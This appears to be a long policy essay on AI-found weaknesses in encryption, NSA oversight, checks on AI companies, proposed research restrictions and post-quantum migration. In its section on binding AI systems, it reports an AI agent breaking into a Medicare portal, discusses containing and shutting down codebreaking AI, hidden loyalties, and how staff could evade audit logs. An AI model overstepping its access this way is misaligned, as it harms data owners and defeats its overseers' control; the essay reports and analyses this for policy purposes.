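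The real generator uses elliptic curves, but the same trick works with ordinary powers. The generator has a secret number, called its state, and two public constants, say 5 and 10. If the state is 7, it raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 23 and outputs the remainder, 17. It then raises 10 to the power 7, divides by 23 again and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next state. Someone who sees the 17 should not be able to work out the 14. But whoever picked the constants may know that 10 is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. That person can cube 17, divide by 23 to get the remainder 14, and predict every later output. The real generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

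Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone knew the secret relationship. In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about Bullrun, the agency's programme for defeating encryption. A related project cost about $250 million a year and aimed, among other things, to influence commercial products and standards. The documents indicated that the NSA had written the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator in April 2014, almost seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. By then someone else had taken over the back door in Juniper's equipment, which used the same design.

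The NSA also supplied the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 and never properly explained the starting numbers behind them. But according to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reproduced those numbers in October 2026 with an ordinary random-number generator started from the time on a clock. That makes it less likely that the agency went looking for weak curves.

The NSA also issued a public warning this December, which Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, describes as rare. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that it came sooner than even the companies had expected. But the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer, and officials feared that China could steal the work, so the NSA was not giving up a secret that it alone held. The more important question is how it would treat a secret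 that it did hold alone, and the public could hardly observe the answer.

One remedy is to give defensive work and spying to different agencies. A panel appointed by President Obama recommended this in 2013, but in 2016 the NSA moved its defensive and spying staff closer together. Separation would be harder now because, as VandeHei notes, no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the top AI models.

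### What the engineers did

The Internet Engineering Task Force began working against mass surveillance without waiting for governments to reform. Komaitis writes that it set up a mailing list on the subject in August 2013 and held a large meeting in Vancouver that November, called "Hardening the Internet". About 150 engineers met in London early the next year to look for weak points. In RFC 7258, published in May 2014, the task force agreed to treat mass surveillance as an attack, whatever the motive. Designers therefore have to plan for taps by friendly governments as well as by criminals.

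Some participants doubted that a technical body should take such a position. Still, the share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from under a third in early 2014 to around four-fifths by 2020. Free certificates and pressure from browser makers caused much of the increase.

RFC 7258 calls for internet protocols that are harder to monitor on a mass scale. Designers can follow it without knowing who is listening, so it gives some protection even against a holder nobody knows about, who would have more keys to break. It helps much less if the holder can break those keys with little effort. Engineers also wrote it only after a leak had shown them that mass monitoring was happening.

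### Warrants and secret courts

American police generally need a warrant from a judge to read someone's messages. To spy inside the United States, the government usually applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it turned down 11 of about 33,900 applications. That figure makes the court look more compliant than it was, because the government could amend or withdraw a weak application before the judges ruled.

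These courts mostly control whose messages the government may collect, and have much less control over how it decrypts them. The NSA does much of its collection abroad under a 1981 presidential order, without court involvement. Encryption can even weaken legal protection. A 2014 law generally gives agencies five years to delete Americans' communications that they collected without a court order, but it exempts encrypted ones. An agency may therefore keep an archive of unreadable messages until an AI system can read them.

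Surveillance is also hard to challenge in court without proof that it is happening. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a case brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. Four months later Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, with the secret court's approval. The leak gave people the proof they needed to sue. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond the law, and Congress ended it.

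Foreigners have less protection. The constitutional rule on warrants generally doesn't cover them outside the United States. Since 2023, people in the European Union and Britain have been able to complain to a special American review court, but the court doesn't tell them whether anyone spied on them, and a president could abolish the court. European law protects foreigners somewhat more. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people living abroad could complain about interception that Britain carries out on its own territory. Someone in Brazil or Indonesia has little recourse in either system.

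A company cannot lawfully read strangers' messages, because wiretapping and hacking laws forbid it and no judge can give it a warrant. But prosecutors would need evidence to enforce these laws, and decrypting recorded messages leaves none with the victim.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying. The United States Government (2017) published the rules in a charter, which favours disclosure unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. It works as follows:

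1. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat alerts other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five more to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts try to settle it. If that fails, the case goes to a review board on which ten departments and agencies sit, including the CIA, the Commerce Department and the Defense Department, which brings the NSA.
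4. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence. It votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the White House.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The board gives the defensive side several votes, but the public sees almost none of its work, and no court can review it. A report for the 2023 fiscal year gave the number of disclosed flaws as 39 but omitted the number kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the government discloses.

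The process may not handle a mathematical weakness found by a private company well. The charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which should include hearing about it from Anthropic. Mathematical weaknesses aren't excluded, since the charter has a rule for flaws in cryptographic functions that the NSA has approved. But under that rule, anyone in government who finds such a flaw must first tell the NSA, which then submits it to the process.

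Disclosure is harder for elliptic curves because they have no manufacturer. The government can tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows and give it time to write a fix, but to tell everyone who uses elliptic curves how an attack works, it would have to publish the attack. The charter does let the government give advice on defences without revealing the flaw. December's warning looks like an example, but the public doesn't know whether it went through the review board. Agreements with private partners can also restrict what the government discloses, so a company and an agency could in principle use a contract to avoid the process.

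Nothing in the charter binds the company itself. An AI firm that found a weakness could tell nobody, and the process would never begin.

The number of flaws is another problem. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI is finding so many. The board normally meets once a month. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers in a year. If an agency's AI found as many and the board spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 106 eight-hour days.

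The US government has started to build a faster way to fix software flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, complained that President Trump's executive order of 2 June set out how to measure AI's ability to find flaws but not how the flaws would reach defenders. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that is supposed to check flaws and coordinate the fixes. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the heads of the NSA and of the civilian cybersecurity agency among its members. Gold Eagle could speed up software repairs, but it doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, and the NSA still has a reason to want some flaws left open.

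### Logs that are hard to rewrite

A technical check can limit, or at least record, what the holder's staff do with the AI. In a tamper-evident log, for example, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An inspector who has kept yesterday's final 32-byte hash can detect changes to any entry made before then.

Such a log shows that nobody has deleted anything, but staff could still avoid recording some uses by running a second copy of the model on other machines. They could also have the AI find a mathematical shortcut once, with every step logged, and then write the shortcut into an ordinary program. That program could decrypt messages for years without the AI or any new log entries.

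Inspectors might do better by watching how much computing the holder uses. If they can see what every chip is doing, an attack that costs $10 million a key would be hard to hide, but one that costs a tenth of a cent a key would go unnoticed among a company's other work. Neither the log nor this monitoring helps if the holder keeps the whole project secret, because no outsider will be checking.

### Three keys out of five

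Another check is to require several people to approve each use. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can enforce this mathematically. It splits a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild the key, but any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 12, the secret that the bank and the browser agreed on earlier, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The person splitting it picks two random numbers, say 4 and 1, and forms 12 + 4x + x². The five shares are the remainders when the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are divided by 23, which are 17, 1, 10, 21 and 11. The first three people can recover the key by calculating 3 × 17 − 3 × 1 + 10 = 58 and dividing by 23, which leaves a remainder of 12.

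The first two people alone can compute 3 × 17 − 3 × 1 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The key is therefore 2 plus the third share, minus 23 if the total is 23 or more. The third share could be any number from 0 to 22, so the key could be too. Like the one-time pad, this scheme stays secure whatever mathematics the attacker knows, including an undisclosed way to break elliptic-curve cryptography.

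AI Frontiers suggests splitting session keys among several intermediaries if public-key encryption fails and people have to trust intermediaries to deliver them. In a simple version, a browser connecting to a bank would split each key into five shares and send each share through a different intermediary. If the intermediaries were in different countries, no single government's court order could force enough of them to cooperate. The commentary accepts that this would be weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which doesn't require trusting any provider.

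Any three intermediaries that collude can rebuild every key, and neither the customer nor the bank would notice. Suppose the five intermediaries are in the United States, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and Brazil. The first three countries have shared intelligence since the 1940s, so their agencies could pool the shares under existing arrangements. If the Canadian intermediary were in India instead, the United States and Britain would need a third share, which they might get by hacking another intermediary or secretly buying one, as the CIA did with Crypto AG.

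Hacking is the bigger worry if the holder's AI is good at it. The table assumes that the holder has an equal and independent chance of corrupting or breaking into each party.

| Chance for each party | One party holds the key | Any three of five can rebuild it | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 33% |

Three-of-five sharing is much safer than trusting a single party if each party is hard to break into, but less safe if each is easy to break into, because the holder has five targets and needs only three. If all five run the same software, one secret flaw could let the holder into all of them. Requiring all five to approve is safer against abuse but less practical, because if each party has a 10% chance of being unreachable, 41% of legitimate requests would fail.

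Splitting session keys would protect people even from a holder they have never heard of, provided the keys were already being split. Splitting control over the AI itself would help only if the people who must approve its use had been told about the capability.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Outsiders now work inside the two companies that found the elliptic-curve weakness. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each group works within an agreed scope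 and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Such inspectors are more likely than other outsiders to notice a secret codebreaking project, because they can talk to staff and see unreleased models. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, they are there at the company's invitation, so the company could end the arrangement or keep a project outside the agreed scope. They would find it even harder to report a discovery that the government had classified.

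Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Audits could still help if the standards covered who may use unreleased models and for what, but they would not reveal much about a project that the company left out of its records.

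The remaining check is the staff, who are the only people sure to know about a secret project. One contractor made Bullrun public, and the US government then charged him with espionage. Californian law protects employees who report a crime, such as illegal interception, to the authorities. A 2025 state law adds protection for AI safety staff, but it concentrates on catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, which would not include secretly reading a rival's email. Constantin relays a report that the NSA may require security clearances for AI work on cryptography, which would make speaking out riskier.

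On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

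Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company does need to stop staff from passing around secrets, such as a method for breaking encryption. But inspectors rely on employees to tell them where to look. If employees think they could be fired for a badly judged message to METR, they will say less, whatever OpenAI's real reasons were.

VandeHei describes another check on the companies, which the public hardly knew about. The NSA examines unreleased models, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several with little public explanation. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and thinks the cooperation over encryption was sensible. These reviews may well stop a company from misusing a codebreaking AI, but they do nothing to stop the NSA, which learns more about such systems from each one it examines.

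### Binding the AI system as well

All these checks assume that the AI does only what its owner wants. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

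A judge's refusal or a missing third share would stop a person who follows the rules or lacks the key, but not an AI agent that already has an internet connection and the skill to break in. A codebreaking AI therefore needs limits of its own. Its owner can run it on machines with no outside connection, keep it away from archives of recorded traffic, and store its logs where it can't edit them. Someone should also be able to shut it down mid-task. The owner can do all this even in a secret project, and has good reason to, because an escaped agent could expose the secret. If the limits fail, though, the victims depend on the owner to tell them, and the Australians waited about three months to be told.

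Developers could also train the AI to refuse illegal spying, even when the order comes from the chief executive or a head of state. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules like this to prevent coups, along with tests for hidden loyalties that somebody may have trained into a model. Refusals would work even inside a secret project with no judge or inspector. The holder could retrain the AI to comply, but would need skilled staff, some of whom might object.

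## Should governments restrict AI research on breaking encryption?

An AI that refuses all codebreaking is no use to spies, but researchers also can't use it to test whether an encryption method is safe. In December 2026 the NSA was considering rules that would limit such research at American AI companies. There is a good case for delaying the publication of practical attacks on encryption in use, but a weaker one for stopping the research, because researchers in other countries would continue it.

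### The NSA's three proposals

According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) has shown AI companies three proposals. The first would require people in the industry to have a US security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography. The second would require companies to limit how far commercial users can search encryption methods for weaknesses. The third would give the NSA a first look at any significant finding from AI codebreaking.

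The NSA was already asking for more access to AI models in the summer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An executive order also set up classified tests of models' hacking skills and, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. However, testing a model gives the government much less control than deciding what research its owner may do.

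Reuters could not establish whether the new rules would be legally binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. A rule that covered only unreleased models at three companies might affect a few dozen people, while one that covered everyone who uses AI to study ciphers would affect a large part of academic cryptography. The government often requires security clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, has traditionally policed exports of cryptography.

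### The pauses

Anthropic reportedly paused its AI-enabled encryption research in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that OpenAI also paused in November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied.

The request may have allowed some work to continue. *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026), cites a Financial Times report that the NSA wanted further research confined to small teams cooperating with the agency. That would help explain how OpenAI replicated Anthropic's elliptic-curve finding in November. Anthropic also published its lattice papers on 30 November, but it may have finished the research before its pause.

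The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was protecting AI companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and staff. The statement is compatible with a pause in cryptography research if the agency meant AI progress as a whole.

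The same day, Anthropic announced in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* that customers may not use Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from breaking encryption*, reports that filters now enforce the ban on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers may still look for bugs in cryptographic software. Anthropic has therefore put a version of the NSA's second proposal into effect before any government has publicly ordered it.

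### Why restrict it?

Supporters of restriction worry most about how long it takes to replace broken encryption. Replacing a common method takes years, so publishing a practical attack on it would help attackers long before it helped most defenders. Keeping the attack unpublished might not be enough, because someone could steal it, as US officials feared China would. According to VandeHei, the companies had told the government that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power.

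On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He treated encryption as a special case, so he was not arguing for government control of AI research in general. Two days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that government institutions and national laboratories might be the only ones allowed to have certain dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption.

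Altman's argument about legitimacy has merit, since nobody elected OpenAI to decide whose messages stay private. But nobody outside the government and the companies has seen the NSA's requests, and no legislature has voted on them. A public law with a right of appeal would fit his argument better than the NSA's private requests.

Other companies disagree with Smith. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large firms and independent experts say research controls would harm national security.

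### Would a halt delay anyone else?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in disclosing attacks on systems in use, particularly when people need time to repair them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

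Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Supporters of restriction can reply that a temporary monopoly would be enough. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years after talks with the NSA, and even one year would help if people used it to replace the weak encryption method. But IBM's secret ended when two researchers in Israel, who were beyond the reach of American rules, published the idea.

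The more foreign rivals learn from American research, the more a halt to it would delay them. Suppose five American groups and two foreign ones are looking for the same weakness, and each would take two years on average to find it.

| American groups still searching | Average wait for the first discovery | Chance that a foreign group makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 months | 29% |
| 1 | 8 months | 67% |
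| 0 | 12 months | 100% |

If the foreign groups work alone, they take a year on average to find the weakness in each of the three cases. Stopping the American groups doesn't slow them, and it removes any chance that an American group will find the weakness first and warn people. The halt looks much better if the foreign groups can steal every American result immediately. They would have the attack after 3.4 months on average if all five American groups kept working, compared with a year if none did.

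So the disagreement is largely about theft and publication. Tighter security and delayed publication would reduce both risks without stopping the research. But if the companies can't protect their work from foreign spies, the case for a temporary halt is stronger than Goldwasser allows.

One of Reuters' sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison overstates the loss, because the pause applied to one line of research and Anthropic's models could keep improving in the meantime. Anthropic did lose two months in which those models might have found more weaknesses that people needed to know about.

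### Attacking the replacements

The value of that knowledge depends on which method the researchers are attacking. Governments have already told people to move away from elliptic curves, so another attack on those curves might change little. People are now moving to ML-KEM, so finding a serious flaw in it could spare them from adopting the wrong method, while a thorough search that found nothing would be a reason to trust it.

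Anthropic's new policy restricts both kinds of research. As quoted by Grubbs, it covers attacks on current standards, "their post-quantum replacements" and the design of secure communication protocols. It applies even to customers Anthropic has verified for security work. Grubbs argues that engineers need AI to judge how serious an attack is, find the systems it affects and compare possible replacements, and that badly designed filters would hinder all of this. Colleagues have also told Grubbs that the models now refuse their ordinary academic requests.

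Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. Very few people use Opus for cryptographic research, so the change could still affect a large share of their sessions. If one session in 10,000 involved such research, the share could be up to 60%. Anthropic concedes that the filters may block some permitted work, including designing new cryptography and related research in number theory.

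The supporters' best answer is that a filter can't easily tell a defender's request from a criminal's, because both ask for the same mathematics, and anyone who gets an answer can publish or sell it. That justifies restricting attacks on methods already in use, but it does less to justify restricting attacks on candidates that nobody depends on yet. When researchers broke SIKE and HAWK, they helped the people choosing new standards and gave criminals almost nothing to exploit.

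A clearance requirement could also exclude many of the people best able to help. Two Belgian cryptographers designed AES, and American AI companies employ foreign specialists. One of Reuters' sources said some of these specialists could lose access to their own work if it were classified. The companies would have to seek exemptions or assign the research only to Americans.

### The first look

Soghoian objects that nobody can tell whether "the sword or the shield", offense or defense, is in charge at the NSA. An agency that sees every important attack before the public does can use those attacks to decrypt traffic it has already recorded.

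The NSA's role in protecting military systems is a serious argument for notifying it about new attacks, but not for notifying it first or alone. It can't warn the operators of those systems about an attack it has never heard of, and after the AI companies briefed it this year, it issued a public warning within months. But the companies could have given it the same information while also telling other defenders.

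China has tried something similar with software. Since September 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council later traced how the reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and thought the rule was probably one reason. Better detection could explain some of the increase. Any intelligence agency with early access to flaws would have the same opportunity to exploit them, regardless of its country's laws on doing so.

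### Papers and patents

The NSA's worries about public cryptography go back almost to the start of the field. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms export laws. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. The conference went ahead, but because Stanford's lawyers were worried, Martin Hellman presented two papers in place of the students who had helped write them.

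In May 1978 the Justice Department advised that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, makes it very hard for an American government to stop something from being published. Any compulsory review of AI research papers before publication would face the same problem.

The NSA then looked for a voluntary arrangement. Bobby Ray Inman, its director, argued publicly that some research could harm national security. In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended that authors send papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Some researchers took part, which gave the agency early notice of their results. The arrangement had no penalties, and it mattered less as the field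 grew and more of its work came from abroad.

A 1989 dispute showed how easily research could leak despite government efforts to restrict it. Xerox held back Ralph Merkle's paper on fast ciphers after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the US government a narrow legal power to restrict publication. The patent office must order an application kept secret if a defence agency persuades it that publication would harm national security, and an inventor who ignores the order can go to prison. In 1978 George Davida, at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device, and so did a group in Seattle that had designed a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

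In 1987, US officials ordered Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel to keep secret a method of proving one's identity that they had already presented at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help. The Invention Secrecy Act is still in force, with roughly 6,000 secrecy orders in effect in the early 2020s, most of them unrelated to cryptography. It would do little to control AI codebreaking because it applies to patent applications, and a company can use a new attack without filing one.

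### The Clipper chip and export controls

The government next turned to encryption products. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let it keep a spare key to each phone. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that technology companies and security researchers opposed the chip, and that Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it.

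The chip attached a block of data to each call. Investigators could use the block to recover the key, and the receiving device refused calls without a valid one. But the check on the block was only 16 bits long. Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until a false one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on a related device. The call would then be encrypted normally, but investigators could not read it.

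Castro uses this as evidence that government safeguards can create security weaknesses. But the flaw mainly helped users evade government access and did not let strangers listen to their calls. The case is better evidence for letting outsiders try to break a system before people rely on it. A ban on such testing would have barred Blaze from looking for the flaw in the Clipper chip. The government abandoned the chip after few people bought it.

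Export controls lasted longer and had more effect. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could usually export it only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. The machine that tests a trillion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about a second. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used borrowed computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The controls probably made some foreign traffic easier for the NSA to read. They also cost American companies sales to foreign rivals who could offer strong encryption.

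In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. He challenged the export controls in court in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the following year that computer code is a form of speech. An appeals court sided with Bernstein in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case.

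In January 2000, the government dropped most of the restrictions before the panel heard the case, so it never produced a lasting appeals-court ruling. Pressure from the software industry and the spread of foreign encryption had also made the restrictions hard to defend. People who published encryption code still had to email the government a copy or a link, with another copy to the NSA, but they did not have to wait for permission.

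Websites also kept supporting the weak keys after the law ended. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites could still be tricked into using a 512-bit RSA key of the kind once made for export, which cost about $100 to break.

These precedents are an imperfect guide to AI. Export controls and the Clipper chip were meant to limit how well people could protect their data, whereas the NSA's current proposals would limit attempts to break encryption. The research is also done differently. In the 1970s a mathematician could do it with a pencil, but the most capable AI models now run in a few companies' data centres. The government can therefore slow a large share of the research by calling three of those companies, though it can't slow the users of downloadable Chinese models this way.

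### A delay before publication

A narrower rule would let companies do the research but make them wait before publishing a practical attack on an encryption method in use. Security researchers already do this with software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

Cryptographers have delayed publication for longer. In February 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told the chipmaker Infineon that its chips generated weak RSA keys. Anyone with the public key could calculate the private one, which would cost up to about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The researchers waited eight months before announcing the problem and another two weeks before publishing the method. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards used the chips, and Estonia had to suspend their certificates.

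Those last two weeks gave less protection than the researchers had hoped, because Bernstein, by then a professor, and his colleague Tanja Lange worked out the attack from the announcement. A delay works best while only the people who can repair the problem know about it. Infineon could repair its own products, but no single organization is responsible for elliptic curves.

For a widely used method, 90 days would also be too short. If 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems switched each month, 73% would still be vulnerable after three months, 28% after a year and 8% after two years. But a two-year delay would give whoever had the attack two years to use it. One compromise is to set a deadline of perhaps a year and require anyone who wants longer to persuade a panel of outside cryptographers. Unlike an open-ended secrecy rule, this would stop an agency from keeping a weakness secret for as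 long as it was useful.

### Telling defenders first

Companies could report attacks to an agency whose only job is defence. Germany has one, the Federal Office for Information Security, which grew out of the codebreaking arm of the country's foreign intelligence service and split from it in 1991. In the United States, the obvious candidates are the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

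Sending the reports to either civilian agency would not keep them from the NSA, because the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would require the agency to pass them to a secretariat that the NSA runs. Congress would have to exempt these reports from the process or forbid the NSA from using them for spying, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the NSA obeyed. The civilian agencies would also need more cryptographers.

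Notifying the NSA, a civilian agency and a few independent cryptographers on the same day may be more realistic. The NSA would still get the attack, but it could not keep it secret, because the others would know about it and about the publication deadline. Telling more people would increase the risk of a leak. But if each of ten outsiders had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the attack over a year, they would add only about one percentage point to that risk, which seems acceptable in return for having witnesses.

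### Exemptions for researchers

Limits on public models would do less damage if they exempted legitimate researchers. Companies could check applicants' identities and record their work, as OpenAI does for hacking tools. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate access for themselves while start-ups and independent researchers go without. Published criteria that don't depend on an applicant's employer or nationality would reduce that problem, though companies would still have to judge whether an unknown student in another country planned to use the model for research or theft.

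Exempting certain targets from restrictions is simpler than vetting people. Anyone could use AI to attack proposed methods not yet in use, or shortened versions of ciphers such as AES. Only attacks on full-strength methods in use would need approval. This rule would have allowed the HAWK result and the attack on seven rounds of AES.

The exemption would be riskier for elliptic curves. An attack on seven rounds of AES may fail completely against ten, because each round scrambles the data further. A small elliptic curve poses the same kind of problem as a large one, so a new method that works on a 100-bit key might also work on a 256-bit key with more computation. Researchers should therefore need the individual check to test new attacks on small curves, but not to attack shortened ciphers or unused candidates.

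## What must governments do to replace weakened encryption?

Replacing weak encryption stops anyone who knows of the weakness from using it against whatever people send afterwards, whether they are a company, an intelligence agency or a foreign state. Unlike most legal checks, this works even if they have kept their knowledge secret. Restricting research can only delay the discovery of a weakness. Replacing the encryption doesn't stop break-ins through software flaws.

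Governments began replacing vulnerable encryption before the warnings of December 2026, because of the threat from quantum computers. The elliptic-curve weakness makes this work more urgent but hardly changes the steps, because the same post-quantum methods protect against both threats.

### Recordings and Mosca's inequality

Replacing weakened encryption can't protect data that somebody has already copied, because the copy keeps its old encryption. The owner can make some copied data less useful by changing a password, cancelling a bank card or moving an informant named in a message, but nobody can change a medical history.

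Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while it must still be secret.

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years and the migration takes seven. A message sent on the last day of the migration must stay secret until year 17, so a break before then exposes messages that are still sensitive. If the break comes in year 12, messages from the first two years no longer need to be secret, but the attacker can read those from the next five. In general, if data must stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years, and the break comes in year z, the attacker can read x + y −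 z years of messages that are still sensitive.

| When the break comes | Exposed with a 7-year migration | Exposed with a 3-year migration |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 17 years of messages | 13 years |
| In 5 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| In 12 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| In 17 years | None | None |

In the top row, people sent 10 years of those messages before the migration began, so no amount of hurry would protect them.

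The test is pessimistic in some ways, because it assumes that someone is recording everything and that all the data stays on the old method until the last day. If an organisation moved an equal share of its traffic each year, a break in year 12 would expose about 1.8 years of messages instead of five. Moving the most sensitive data first would reduce the harm further. The main difficulty is that z, the number of years until the encryption can be broken, is a guess. For elliptic curves, it may already be zero for anyone willing to spend millions of dollars to break a key.

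Replacing signatures is usually less urgent than replacing key exchanges, because old recordings don't help a forger, who needs a key that people still trust on the day of the forgery. That order makes sense if the danger is a quantum computer in the 2030s, but less sense for the rumoured attack on elliptic curves. Breaking each key that way would cost $10 million or more, so an attacker would gain most from a signing key that millions of devices trust. Governments that take the rumour seriously should therefore replace those few keys first.

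### Finding the old encryption

An organisation can't replace encryption it doesn't know it has, so the guidance that the NSA (2026) issued on 2 December starts with an inventory. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers network protocols, software libraries, hardware, certificate systems and applications separately. A payroll program may contain no cryptography of its own but use a library that relies on another for encryption, and the program's owner may not know about either library.

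*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, recommends automated tools that search programs and monitor networks for old encryption methods. The results go into a list called a cryptographic bill of materials. Agencies have to guard this list because it would also show an attacker which systems are still weak.

Vought told civilian agencies to start with systems whose failure would do the most damage and those holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030. The agencies had until 22 October to submit their plans.

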